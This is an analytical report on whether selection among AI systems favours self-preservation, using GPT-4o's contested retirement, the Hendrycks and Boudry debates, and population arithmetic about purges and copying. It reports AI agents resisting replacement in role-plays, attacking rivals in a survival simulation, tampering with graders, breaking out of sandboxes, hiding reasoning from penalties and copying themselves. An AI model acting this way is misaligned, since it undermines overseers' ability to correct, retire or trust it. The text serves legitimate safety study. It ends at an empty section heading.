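OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o from the service. It brought GPT-4o back after users protested, then retired it six months later.

Users objected at once on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after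 user complaints* (2025) dates Altman's announcement of the model's return to Tuesday 12 August. Paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at perhaps 100,000 people. The campaign resumed, but this time OpenAI retired the model, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

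GPT-4o lasted longer than that in the API, the service developers use to build models into their own software. Wu notes that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving only older snapshots. OpenAI's retirement schedule lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last two dated versions of the main model and any variants that customers have fine-tuned from them.

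In the fixed-places model, we can treat each ChatGPT user as a place and the model they use as its occupant. The protest gave GPT-4o a survival advantage, and it stayed in the service for 190 days after losing its position as the default. But OpenAI was filling nearly every new place with a newer model. In February 2026, petitioners complained that ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). They gave this as a reason to distrust the 0.1% figure, which may well understate how many people wanted the model. The automatic switching and the limit on free users also explain why GPT-4o could not spread by surviving longer.

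Some users tried something closer to copying. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people who set up their own versions of GPT-4o through the API and used the original to train them. These versions would pass on some of the model's manner, but any that still call the API will stop working when OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI also wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, part of what users liked may have reached far more people through these successors than through GPT-4o's reprieve.

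The campaign was still going in October 2026, with 23,930 signatures on its main petition. 量子位 reports that its demands shrank from restoring the model, to releasing its weights, to a promise not to delete them. Anthropic, another AI company, had made such a promise about its own publicly released models in November 2025. Stored weights survive, but they take up no place in the population and produce no copies until someone runs them, so preserving them does not increase the model's share.

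### Did the model bring about its own reprieve?

GPT-4o's return shows that users can delay a model's retirement. It is much weaker evidence that the model had a self-preserving disposition, because users had plenty of reasons to object that didn't depend on the model's dispositions.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6–14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Posts complaining about a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights. People with that complaint might have defended any model they were used to. Wu found a similar mixture in 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users'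 rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Both samples come from people who chose to post under the campaign's hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, so we can't learn much about ordinary users from either.

Where the attachment did come from the model's warmth, training is enough to explain it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the flattery to lapses in quality control, and notes that OpenAI released the update partly because users had rated it well in trials. A company that trains a model to please people will probably get a model that people don't want to lose, even if the model has no aim of its own.

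However, the arithmetic depends on what a disposition does, whatever its purpose. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If GPT-4o's warmth caused the reprieve, that warmth was self-preserving in the relevant sense, and we should count models that share it as carriers.

In June 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler published separate tests of how GPT-4o behaved when it faced replacement. The model played safety-critical software, such as a scuba diving program, and could either hand over to a safer program or secretly stay in control. iAfrica reports that it avoided handing over in up to 72% of scenarios, but that the result depended a lot on how Adler framed them. These were role-plays, and nothing in them connects that behaviour to the protests two months later.

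The more basic difficulty is that GPT-4o's reprieve is a single case. Hermida and Okasha compare the survival of a single lineage to one toss of a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias was responsible. GPT-4o's second retirement doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, so its supporters didn't win it a later retirement date than those models had.

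To estimate a for models like GPT-4o, someone would have to compare many retirements and check whether models that users are attached to stay in service longer than otherwise similar models. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that companies may keep such models running longer than is technically optimal. Even if most companies did this, the models would only last longer, and they would still need someone to copy them in order to spread.

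## Is self-preservation an advantage at all, and does it stay one as it spreads?

Every takeover time so far depends on s being positive. But operators may retire self-preserving agents sooner than others, or avoid copying them. Then s is negative, and the trait becomes rarer each period. At s = −5%, carriers fall from 1% of a population to 0.01% in 90 periods (own calculation). Much of the debate about AI evolution is about whether s is positive or negative, although participants rarely use numbers.

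### The case that competition favours self-preservation

The best-known argument for a positive s is in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which starts by applying Lewontin's three conditions to AI. He expects there to be many AI agents rather than one, and expects them to differ because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different jobs. In his view, later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify existing agents or reuse their data and designs. He also expects some agents to spread more than others because more people adopt or imitate them.

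His next premise is that self-preservation helps an agent spread. He imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are much more likely to switch off the first. An AI could make itself hard to remove by getting people to depend on it, or by persuading them that an easy off switch makes it less reliable.

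Hendrycks's last premise is that competition between companies and between countries will push them to hand over more decisions to AIs and check the results less. He argues that they will also accept weaker constraints, because an agent willing to break a rule unnoticed has more options than one that never breaks it, and that developers who refuse will lose ground to competitors. He concludes that the most influential agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, whether or not they intend to.

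The story of the two AIs supports a positive survival advantage, a, but s also depends on copying. Hendrycks relies on his premise that later agents resemble earlier ones to account for copying. But he counts a new model trained on the same data as resembling the old one, and such a model may not have the disposition. His comparison also changes two things at once, because the AI that a company has integrated into its operations is probably more useful too.

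Hendrycks points out that selfish agents, in his sense, don't always preserve themselves. An agent may spread its information better by sacrificing itself for relatives, as a worker bee does. Similarly, AI agents that shut down promptly when told to could spread more than those that resist. Suppose operators retire these cooperative agents 10% more often than others because they are easier to stop, but trust them more and copy them 20% more often. If operators fill every empty place by copying an existing agent, the cooperative agents spread and the resistant ones die out (own calculation).

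Hendrycks also says that anyone who thinks natural selection among AIs will be negligible has to argue either that it won't happen or that it will be weak, which would require slow adaptation, few distinct agents and little competition. This is fair, but it amounts to asking for an estimate of s, and he doesn't give one either.

### The case that people breed AI for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it therefore favours selfishness. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them but has produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly because owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion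 that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems meet it easily, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also expect people to weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. If they are right, a and c are both negative, and carriers die out whatever the copied share is.

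Hendrycks thinks competition will override what people would prefer to select. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, because customers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has far more uses and even its engineers don't understand much of how it works. But animal breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could fully control AI reproduction and breed for lethality.

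Operators may not need to watch very closely to cancel the carriers' advantage. Suppose they retire 10% of agents each period, fill every place by copying, and copy carriers 10% more often because carriers do better work. Each carrier then gains only one extra copy per hundred periods. Operators would cancel that gain by catching and removing about one in 90 of the carriers left after retirement each period (own calculation).

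However, with the same numbers, a small change in the detection rate can flip the sign of s. It is slightly negative if the operators catch 1.2% of carriers a period, but slightly positive if carriers get a little better at hiding and the rate falls to 1%. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. They also doubt that it could build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. That is a good reply to a theory of how the trait begins, but it doesn't help much if a few agents already have the trait.

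Harsher penalties don't always discourage self-serving behaviour in AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who penalise AI lineages they judge to be self-serving, sometimes wrongly. Penalties have to be strong enough to discourage self-serving behaviour, but if they are too strong, AI lineages do better by appearing to comply or by evading control than by complying. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

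In the model, helpful AI might also win without punishment, because AI instances that share weights and hardware can all fail together, and people then decide which ones to restore. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped them, helping is an advantage in the long run, even though it uses up an AI's resources in ordinary times. This works only if people can tell which instances were helpful and the AIs can't easily restore themselves.

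Breeding for docility can even produce a kind of self-preservation. An agreeable AI that users can't bear to lose, as some felt about GPT-4o, has a positive a. Boudry and Friederich say that we could describe cocker spaniels' genes as manipulating breeders by making the dogs irresistibly cute, but that this description is unnecessary because the breeders' taste explains everything. They are right about the explanation, but the AI's a is still positive.

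### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, April 2026), falls between these two positions. The distinction between breeder settings, where people control reproduction, and ecosystems, where selection arises from an open environment, comes from this paper. One such ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In an ecosystem, no developer fills empty places with a standard version, so the copied share is 100% and carriers spread if a + c is above zero.

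Müller and his co-authors also criticise the comparison with domestic animals. They point out that farmers select for traits such as milk flavour and coat colour, which don't affect whether they can control the animal, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. This is decent evidence that ability alone doesn't produce a self-preserving disposition. It is weaker evidence about an agent with a cloud account, because a chess program has no way to act on such a disposition.

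Another objection is that nobody controls copying centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and the users, hobbyists and criminals who do so may select for different things than the original developer did. Boudry answers that this is still selective breeding, since medieval farmers had no central plan either, and that a variety of aims should make it less likely that all AIs end up with the same trait.

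But different aims don't simply cancel out. If two fleets of equal size each start with 1% carriers, and s is +5% in one and −5% in the other, the average s is zero. After 94 periods, though, carriers make up half of the first fleet and almost none of the second, which is 25% of all agents (own calculation). Having many breeders can limit how far a trait spreads, as in the second fleet, but it doesn't keep the trait rare. Whether a selector is blind doesn't affect s either. If a scammer keeps copying the agents that best avoid takedown, avoiding takedown is an advantage, whatever the scammer intended.

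Boudry and his opponents both expect that, in the wild, imperfect attempts at eradication would favour the agents that are hardest to eradicate, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a security team removes 90% of ordinary escaped agents but only 80% of those that are better at hiding. Then 10% of the ordinary agents and 20% of the hiders survive, so the ratio of hiders to ordinary agents doubles in a single sweep, even though both groups shrink (own calculation). Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

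Biology suggests that escaped AIs might not thrive at first. According to the review *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication can make animals and plants less able to live in the wild, though many have gone feral anyway. But even if most escaped AIs survived poorly, s could still be positive or negative, because it measures how well carriers do relative only to other escapees.

In a comment for *PNAS* condensed from his essay, Boudry argued that the paper had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. Deception could give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain the ability to replicate. They cite one study in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt,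 and another in which models copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they make an ecosystem possible. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits. Separately from the claim about docility, Boudry argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. If nothing a deployed model does affects whether people keep or copy it, a and c are zero in deployment, and only the developers' choices between releases matter.

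That seems too strong as a general rule. Hendrycks notes that an AI can gain users by only appearing to be useful. If a company clones the agents with the best performance reports, an agent that exaggerates its results will leave more copies. But the reply from Müller and his co-authors doesn't establish a positive s either. Testers who can't see a trait can't select against it, which moves s from a negative value towards zero. Something else has to favour carriers before s rises above zero. The self-copying studies come closest to showing such an advantage, because an agent that copies itself doesn't have to wait for an operator to do it. They show that agents can copy themselves, but not how often deployed agents do so or how many of the copies last.

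The table restates each position in terms of a, c and f. The signs are interpretations of the arguments, since none of these people used the symbols or gave magnitudes.

| Position | Survival advantage (a) | Copying advantage (c) | Copied share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Positive, because people depend on some agents | Positive, because competition rewards weak constraints | High, because later agents resemble earlier ones |
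| Boudry and Friederich | Negative, because people remove selfish systems | Negative, because people prefer docile ones | Any value, as long as people control it |
| Boudry, on deployed models | About zero | About zero | Makes no difference to the sign |
| Müller and colleagues, breeders | Negative if people can detect the trait | Varies with what each selector wants | Set by people |
| Müller and colleagues, ecosystems | Positive, because removal misses the best evaders | Positive, because agents can copy themselves | About 100% |

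### Building a trait and spreading one

Boudry writes in his essay that a desire for self-preservation doesn't arise automatically as AI gets smarter, so either someone has to program it or it has to come from "thousands of generations of blind selection". If every way a disposition could become common took that many generations, the takeover times in the earlier table would be far too short.

Thousands of periods is a reasonable guess for how long evolution takes to build a complex trait from nothing, because the trait requires many small changes, each of which has to appear and then become common. Suppose a drive for self-preservation needs ten changes, one after another, and each starts in one agent in 10,000 with an advantage of 5%. Each change takes 189 periods to reach half of the population, so ten take about 1,900 periods and twenty take about 3,800, not counting the wait for each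 change to appear (own calculation).

Spreading a trait that some agents already have takes only one of those steps. Carriers that start at one in 10,000 would need more than 1,000 periods only if s were below about 0.9% (own calculation). Boudry's remark is therefore about where carriers come from and is of little use for estimating how long they will take to spread.

In the same essay, he objects to comparing evolvable AI with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years. That is how long it took to build a working virus, but the Alpha variant started with one and needed only about three months to displace the older lineages in England.

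Carriers could also arise without programming or blind selection, because language models learn from text written by people, who mostly want to stay alive. Boudry explains deceptive behaviour in this way, arguing that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. He considers this only the appearance of deception, but an agent that copies itself while playing a role still produces a real copy. However, if the behaviour depends on the story, a copy given a different task, such as preparing tax returns, may never show it. This objection is stronger than the one about time, because it means that copies of carriers often won't be carriers.

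Building may not take thousands of generations either. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated species instead of waiting for the right mutations. A language model could similarly work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to change in large, designed leaps, which they use to argue that AI evolution isn't very Darwinian. But large leaps would also mean fewer generations.

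In another model, Lo and Zhao let agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. More variants always speed up adaptation. On easy problems the gain keeps growing with the number of variants, while on hard ones it approaches a ceiling. If the test measures the wrong thing, extra variants only make the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner. A company that let its agents rewrite themselves and scored them on uptime could unintentionally produce self-preserving agents within a few rounds.

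### What experiments have measured

Some language models act to preserve themselves, at least in simulations. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a simple world on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent loses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put, gains 50 when it finds food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can use 150 units to reproduce. It can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to try to survive.

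In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. The experimenters then added a sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Flash's to zero, while Pro's stayed at 50%.

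Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop may mean its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. But if one sentence can remove most of a behaviour, the behaviour depends heavily on how the model interprets its situation, and operators change that interpretation whenever they give a copy a new job. The rates are also imprecise, since all are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If there were six, five attacks are compatible with a true rate from 36% to almost 100%, and no attacks with a true rate as high as 46% (own calculation, 95% intervals).

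In another test, experimenters told agents to fetch treasure. The path was either safe or crossed a poison zone that would kill them. On the safe path, every model except GPT-4o mini always complied. With the poison, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, so the more capable models were generally more likely to follow the instruction when it would kill them.

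The agents that refused lived longer in the simulation, but an operator who wanted the treasure would probably replace them. The disposition's advantage, *a*, can therefore be positive when the environment determines which agents survive and negative when customers do. This makes it hard to apply results from simulated worlds to companies.

The study also doesn't show that self-preserving agents leave more copies. With plenty of food and no attacks allowed, agents running GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps, but Masumori and Ikegami didn't compare how many offspring cautious and reckless agents had. In the two-agent test, neither agent could reproduce. One that killed its neighbour immediately would have about 40 units of energy, enough to stand still for roughly 40 steps, but it needed 150 to make a copy (own calculation).

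Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution describes a much larger case that happened by accident. In a 2026 OpenAI capabilities test, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's production systems. Fooling a grader helps an agent get copied if a developer uses the grades to decide which agents to copy, though it isn't the same as avoiding shutdown.

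Like Steven Adler's role-plays with GPT-4o, these results are about whether the disposition exists. Neither these experiments nor the *PNAS* exchange reports a measured value of s in deployment. Measuring it would require finding agents with the disposition and otherwise similar agents without it, then counting how many of each an operator retires and copies.

### Advantages that change as the trait spreads

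Even a well-measured s might not stay the same. In the fixed-places model, s shrinks as carriers spread because clean installations replace more of them. It can also change because people or other agents react to how common carriers are. Biologists call this frequency dependence.

Suppose operators overlook stubborn agents while they are rare but start looking for them as incidents accumulate. The agents' advantage would then fall as they spread, as in the simple rule s = 0.05 − 0.5p, where p is the carriers' share. The advantage could instead rise if carriers help each other, for example by restarting sessions that operators have stopped. A lone carrier has nobody to restart it and still risks failing safety tests, so the advantage might be negative at first and rise as carriers become more common, as in s = −0.02 + 0.2p.

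| Share of carriers (p) | s = 0.05 − 0.5p | s = −0.02 + 0.2p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% | −2.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | −1.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | −2.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | −20% | 8.0% |

Both rules give s = 0 at a share of 10%, but the results are opposite. Under s = 0.05 − 0.5p, the carriers' share grows when it is below 10% and shrinks when it is above, so it settles there. Starting from one in 10,000, it reaches 9% after about 189 periods (own calculation). With a constant advantage of 5%, carriers would make up half of the population by then.

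The share at which carriers stop spreading depends on how strongly operators react compared with the carriers' initial advantage. If operators reacted twice as strongly, carriers would stop at 5% instead of 10%. A single purge wouldn't change that limit. If operators cut carriers from 10% to 1% and then reacted only as strongly as before, carriers would return to 9% in about 93 periods (own calculation).

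When s = −0.02 + 0.2p, carriers spread only if they start above 10% of the population. If they start at one in 10,000, their ratio to ordinary agents halves about every 34 periods. If they start at 9%, they also die out, though slowly at first. From 11%, they pass half of the population after about 135 periods, and from 15%, after about 60 (own calculation). Near the 10% threshold, a small difference in the starting share decides whether carriers take over or disappear, whereas it hardly matters when s is constant.

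A developer can carry a rare trait over such a threshold even though selection can't. If a company moves a fifth of its fleet to a new version that happens to have the disposition, carriers start at 20% of that fleet. The threshold may also apply within each company's fleet rather than across all agents. Suppose one company runs 5% of all agents and a fifth of its agents are carriers. Those carriers are only 1% of all agents, but if they help only agents in the same company, their 20% share of the fleet is enough for them to take it over (own calculation).

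Lo and Zhao find a threshold among people rather than AIs. People keep checking which AI systems deserve support only when enough others already do, even if checking brings them some private benefit. Checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of better-behaved AI, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Once too few people check, AI lineages have less reason to be helpful, so the remaining checkers benefit less from checking. Self-serving AI would then gain an advantage without changing its behaviour.

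The total number of AIs can matter too. If people can restore only a limited number of systems, each AI gets less help as the population grows, and so benefits less from being helpful. In Lo and Zhao's model, this can eventually eliminate helpful behaviour if the AI population can keep growing without human assistance.

Changes in s as the trait spreads are hard to detect while carriers are rare. Under s = 0.05 − 0.5p, carriers that start at one in 10,000 reach 1% after about 97 periods, compared with 95 if s stays at 5% (own calculation). An auditor would need extremely good data to notice the difference. Comparing fleets with different shares of carriers would work better. If s is 4% in a fleet with 2% carriers and 1% in a similar fleet with 8%, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at a share of 10%.

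## How much survives imperfect copying and retraining?

The calculations so far assume that every copy of a carrier is also a carrier. But a copy can lose the disposition when someone edits its instructions, runs it on a different model or trains it further. The copying fidelity, h, is the chance that a copy keeps the disposition. In the fixed-places model, only a share h of a carrier's copies are then carriers, so carriers spread only if a + f·h(1 + c) is greater than 1 (own calculation).

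Because f and h multiply, their product can be too low even when both are fairly high. With a = 10% and c = 20%, f·h has to exceed 75% for the trait to spread. If a company fills 85% of its empty places with copies, and 85% of carriers' copies keep the trait, f·h is only 72% and carriers slowly die out.

### How copying errors cap the carriers' share

Copying errors also limit how common carriers can become. Suppose a company replaces its whole fleet every period with copies of the agents it is retiring, and copies each carrier 1 + s times as often as an ordinary agent. Copies of carriers then make up p(1 + s)/(1 + sp) of the new fleet, and a share h of them keep the trait:

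new p = h·p(1 + s)/(1 + sp)

Setting the new share equal to the old one gives the level at which carriers settle:

resting share = 1 − (1 − h)(1 + s)/s

With s = 10% and h = 95%, the formula gives a carrier share of 45%. In a fleet of 10,000 agents with 4,500 carriers, the company makes about 4,737 copies of carriers. About 237 of them lose the trait, which leaves 4,500 again. If the formula gives a negative number, carriers die out.

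| Relative advantage (s) | h = 90% | h = 95% | h = 99% | h = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 79% | 98% |
| 10% | 0% | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

When the carriers' advantage, s, is small, they spread only if the copying error rate is below roughly s, and they exceed half of the population only if it is below roughly half of s. These thresholds are this report's own calculations and assume that ordinary agents never turn into carriers.

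Copying errors also slow the spread. With s = 10% and perfect copying, carriers that start at one in 10,000 pass half of the population after 97 periods. With h = 95% instead, they need about 191 periods to reach 22.5%, half of the 45% at which they level off (own calculation).

A trait with a smaller advantage can therefore beat one with a larger advantage if it copies better. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest", in which organisms on a low, broad plateau of fitness outlast those on a high, narrow peak because offspring easily fall off the peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. Suppose one kind of carrier has s = 20% but h = 85%, and another has s = 5% and h = 99%. While both are rare, the first grows by 2% a period and the second by about 4%, so the second eventually displaces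 the first (own calculation). In the same way, a disposition written into a plain instruction that any model can follow might displace a more effective one that only works with a particular model.

### What a new release has to undo

Copying errors remove a few carriers each period, but a new release can remove most of them at once. If G periods pass between releases, the odds rise over the whole cycle only if

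(1 + s)^G × reset factor > 1

If the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows 5% a week and the developer releases a new version every 26 weeks, the ratio grows 3.6-fold between releases. A screen at each release would have to remove 72% of carriers to cancel that growth. It would have to remove 23% if the ratio grew 1% a week, 92% at 10% a week, and more than 99% at 20% a week (own calculation).

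The screen must also avoid discarding ordinary agents. If it catches 72% of carriers but discards 10% of ordinary agents, the odds fall to 0.28/0.90, or 31%, of their previous value. Carriers would still gain about 11% over the 26 weeks at 5% (own calculation).

Developers rarely publish anything that could serve as a reset factor. As a rough guide, we can use Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. The odds fell from 0.64 to 0.032, which corresponds to a reset factor of 0.05. To make up for that within 26 weeks, carriers would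 have to gain about 12% a week (own calculation).

However, using files from outside a sandbox is a different behaviour from avoiding shutdown. The percentages are also shares of scenarios, not of agents. Every copy of Mythos 5 has the same weights, so 39% doesn't mean that 39 copies in 100 were carriers. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 in between, so the change spans two updates. If both contributed equally, each cut the odds only about 4.5-fold (own calculation).

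Mythos 5.2 also often suspected that it was being tested. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but published little about how it changed the model's behaviour.

Suspicion of being tested could greatly affect this comparison. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and always behaved well when it did, and that suspicion made no difference to Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 was equally likely to suspect a test in every scenario, its true rate of misbehavior would be about 5.4%, and the odds would have fallen elevenfold instead of twentyfold. If it suspected a test only where it would otherwise have misbehaved, its true rate would be 46%, and there would have been no improvement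 (own calculation). The first case seems much more likely, but the published figures don't rule out either.

A single round of retraining can reach a very large population. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But retraining resets only the weights, not an agent's character file or saved notes.

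### Why one purge can outweigh many good periods

Suppose the odds of carriers to non-carriers grow 10% a period for 19 periods, and then the operator removes 90% of the carriers. The odds end at 1.1^19 × 0.1, or 0.61 times their starting value, even though the 20 growth factors average (19 × 1.1 + 0.1)/20 = 1.05, or 5% growth a period.

Growth multiplies, so the right average is the geometric mean, the constant factor that would give the same result if applied every period, and the ordinary average is misleading. Here the geometric mean is the twentieth root of 0.61, or about 0.976, so carriers lose 2.4% a period. After ten cycles, fewer than 1% of the original odds are left. Carriers need about 24 periods of 10% growth to recover from a 90% purge, so they die out if purges are more frequent than that and spread if they are less frequent (own calculation).

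The timing of purges across companies also matters. Suppose 20 companies have equal fleets and each purges its carriers every 20 periods. If they all purge in the same period, the odds fall to 0.61 as before. If they instead take turns, one company per period, and people copy agents between companies often enough to keep carriers evenly spread, carriers grow by 10% in 19 fleets and fall by 90% in one each period, so overall they grow by 5%. After 20 periods, they are 2.65 times as common, although each company has purged just as hard and as often (own calculation). Companies that exchange agents therefore have a reason to coordinate their purges.

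Lo and Zhao find a similar benefit from spreading risk within a lineage. In their model, a lineage whose members all take the same action eventually dies out when that action fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members taking each action matches that action's chance of success. A disposition that affected the behavior of only some of its carriers might survive purges for the same reason.

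### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

Harris extends this kind of arithmetic to AI systems that write their own successors. Biological mutations are small and can reverse, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. He therefore arranges all possible programs in an endlessly branching tree, where each program designs its children and no program appears twice. People control only each program's fitness, which in the model is the computing power they give to its descendants.

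Fitness need not rise in this model, because every program in a line could design a slightly worse successor. To compare lines, Harris defines a program's lineage exponent as its descendants' long-run growth factor per generation. He averages fitness across all the descendants alive in each generation, then takes the geometric mean of those averages over time. The example of the 20 companies used the same two averages, an ordinary one across fleets and a geometric one across periods. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.

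His takeover criterion compares programs that have a trait with those that don't. If the group with the trait keeps growing faster in the long run, its share of the population approaches 100%. This is a stronger definition of takeover than passing half of the population. In the purge example, carriers have a growth exponent of 0.976, compared with 1 for ordinary agents, so they die out however well they do between purges.

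The criterion doesn't settle cases in which copies can lose the trait. With s = 10% and h = 95%, carriers grow by 4.5% a period relative to ordinary agents that have no carrier ancestors. But carriers also keep producing ordinary agents, so in the long run both groups grow at the same rate. Neither takes over, and carriers level off at 45% of the population (own calculation).

A small amount of perfect copying can remove this limit. Harris's locking condition requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. Harris proves that, under this condition, if fitness has an upper bound, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any program can reach. The minimum chance η can be tiny, as long as the same minimum applies to all programs.

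Suppose carriers have settled at 45% of the population, and one in every hundred copies of an ordinary carrier is now locked, while the overall fidelity of such copies stays at 95%. After 45 periods, locked carriers alone make up half of the population, and their share keeps rising towards 100% (own calculation). An exact duplicate of a public model's weights is already close to a locked copy, because it passes on everything in them as long as people only copy it and don't train it further.

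Harris also considers deception. He assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from misleading its evaluators. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both parts rise to their highest reachable values. People who use their own judgement to choose which systems to copy would then be selecting for systems that fool them. He suggests that objective tests could reduce this pressure, but accepts that systems may learn to game them. Systems can also win copies without fooling people, for example by tampering with their grader, as OpenAI agents did in 2026.

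The deception result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, programs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Programs don't communicate or merge, and don't change how they design successors in response to what people do. The model also fixes deception's contribution to fitness, which would fall if people got better at detecting deception as it spread. The theorems describe the limit after unlimited generations, so we can't use them to work out whether a trait needs 50 periods to spread or 50,000.

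### Retraining that adds carriers

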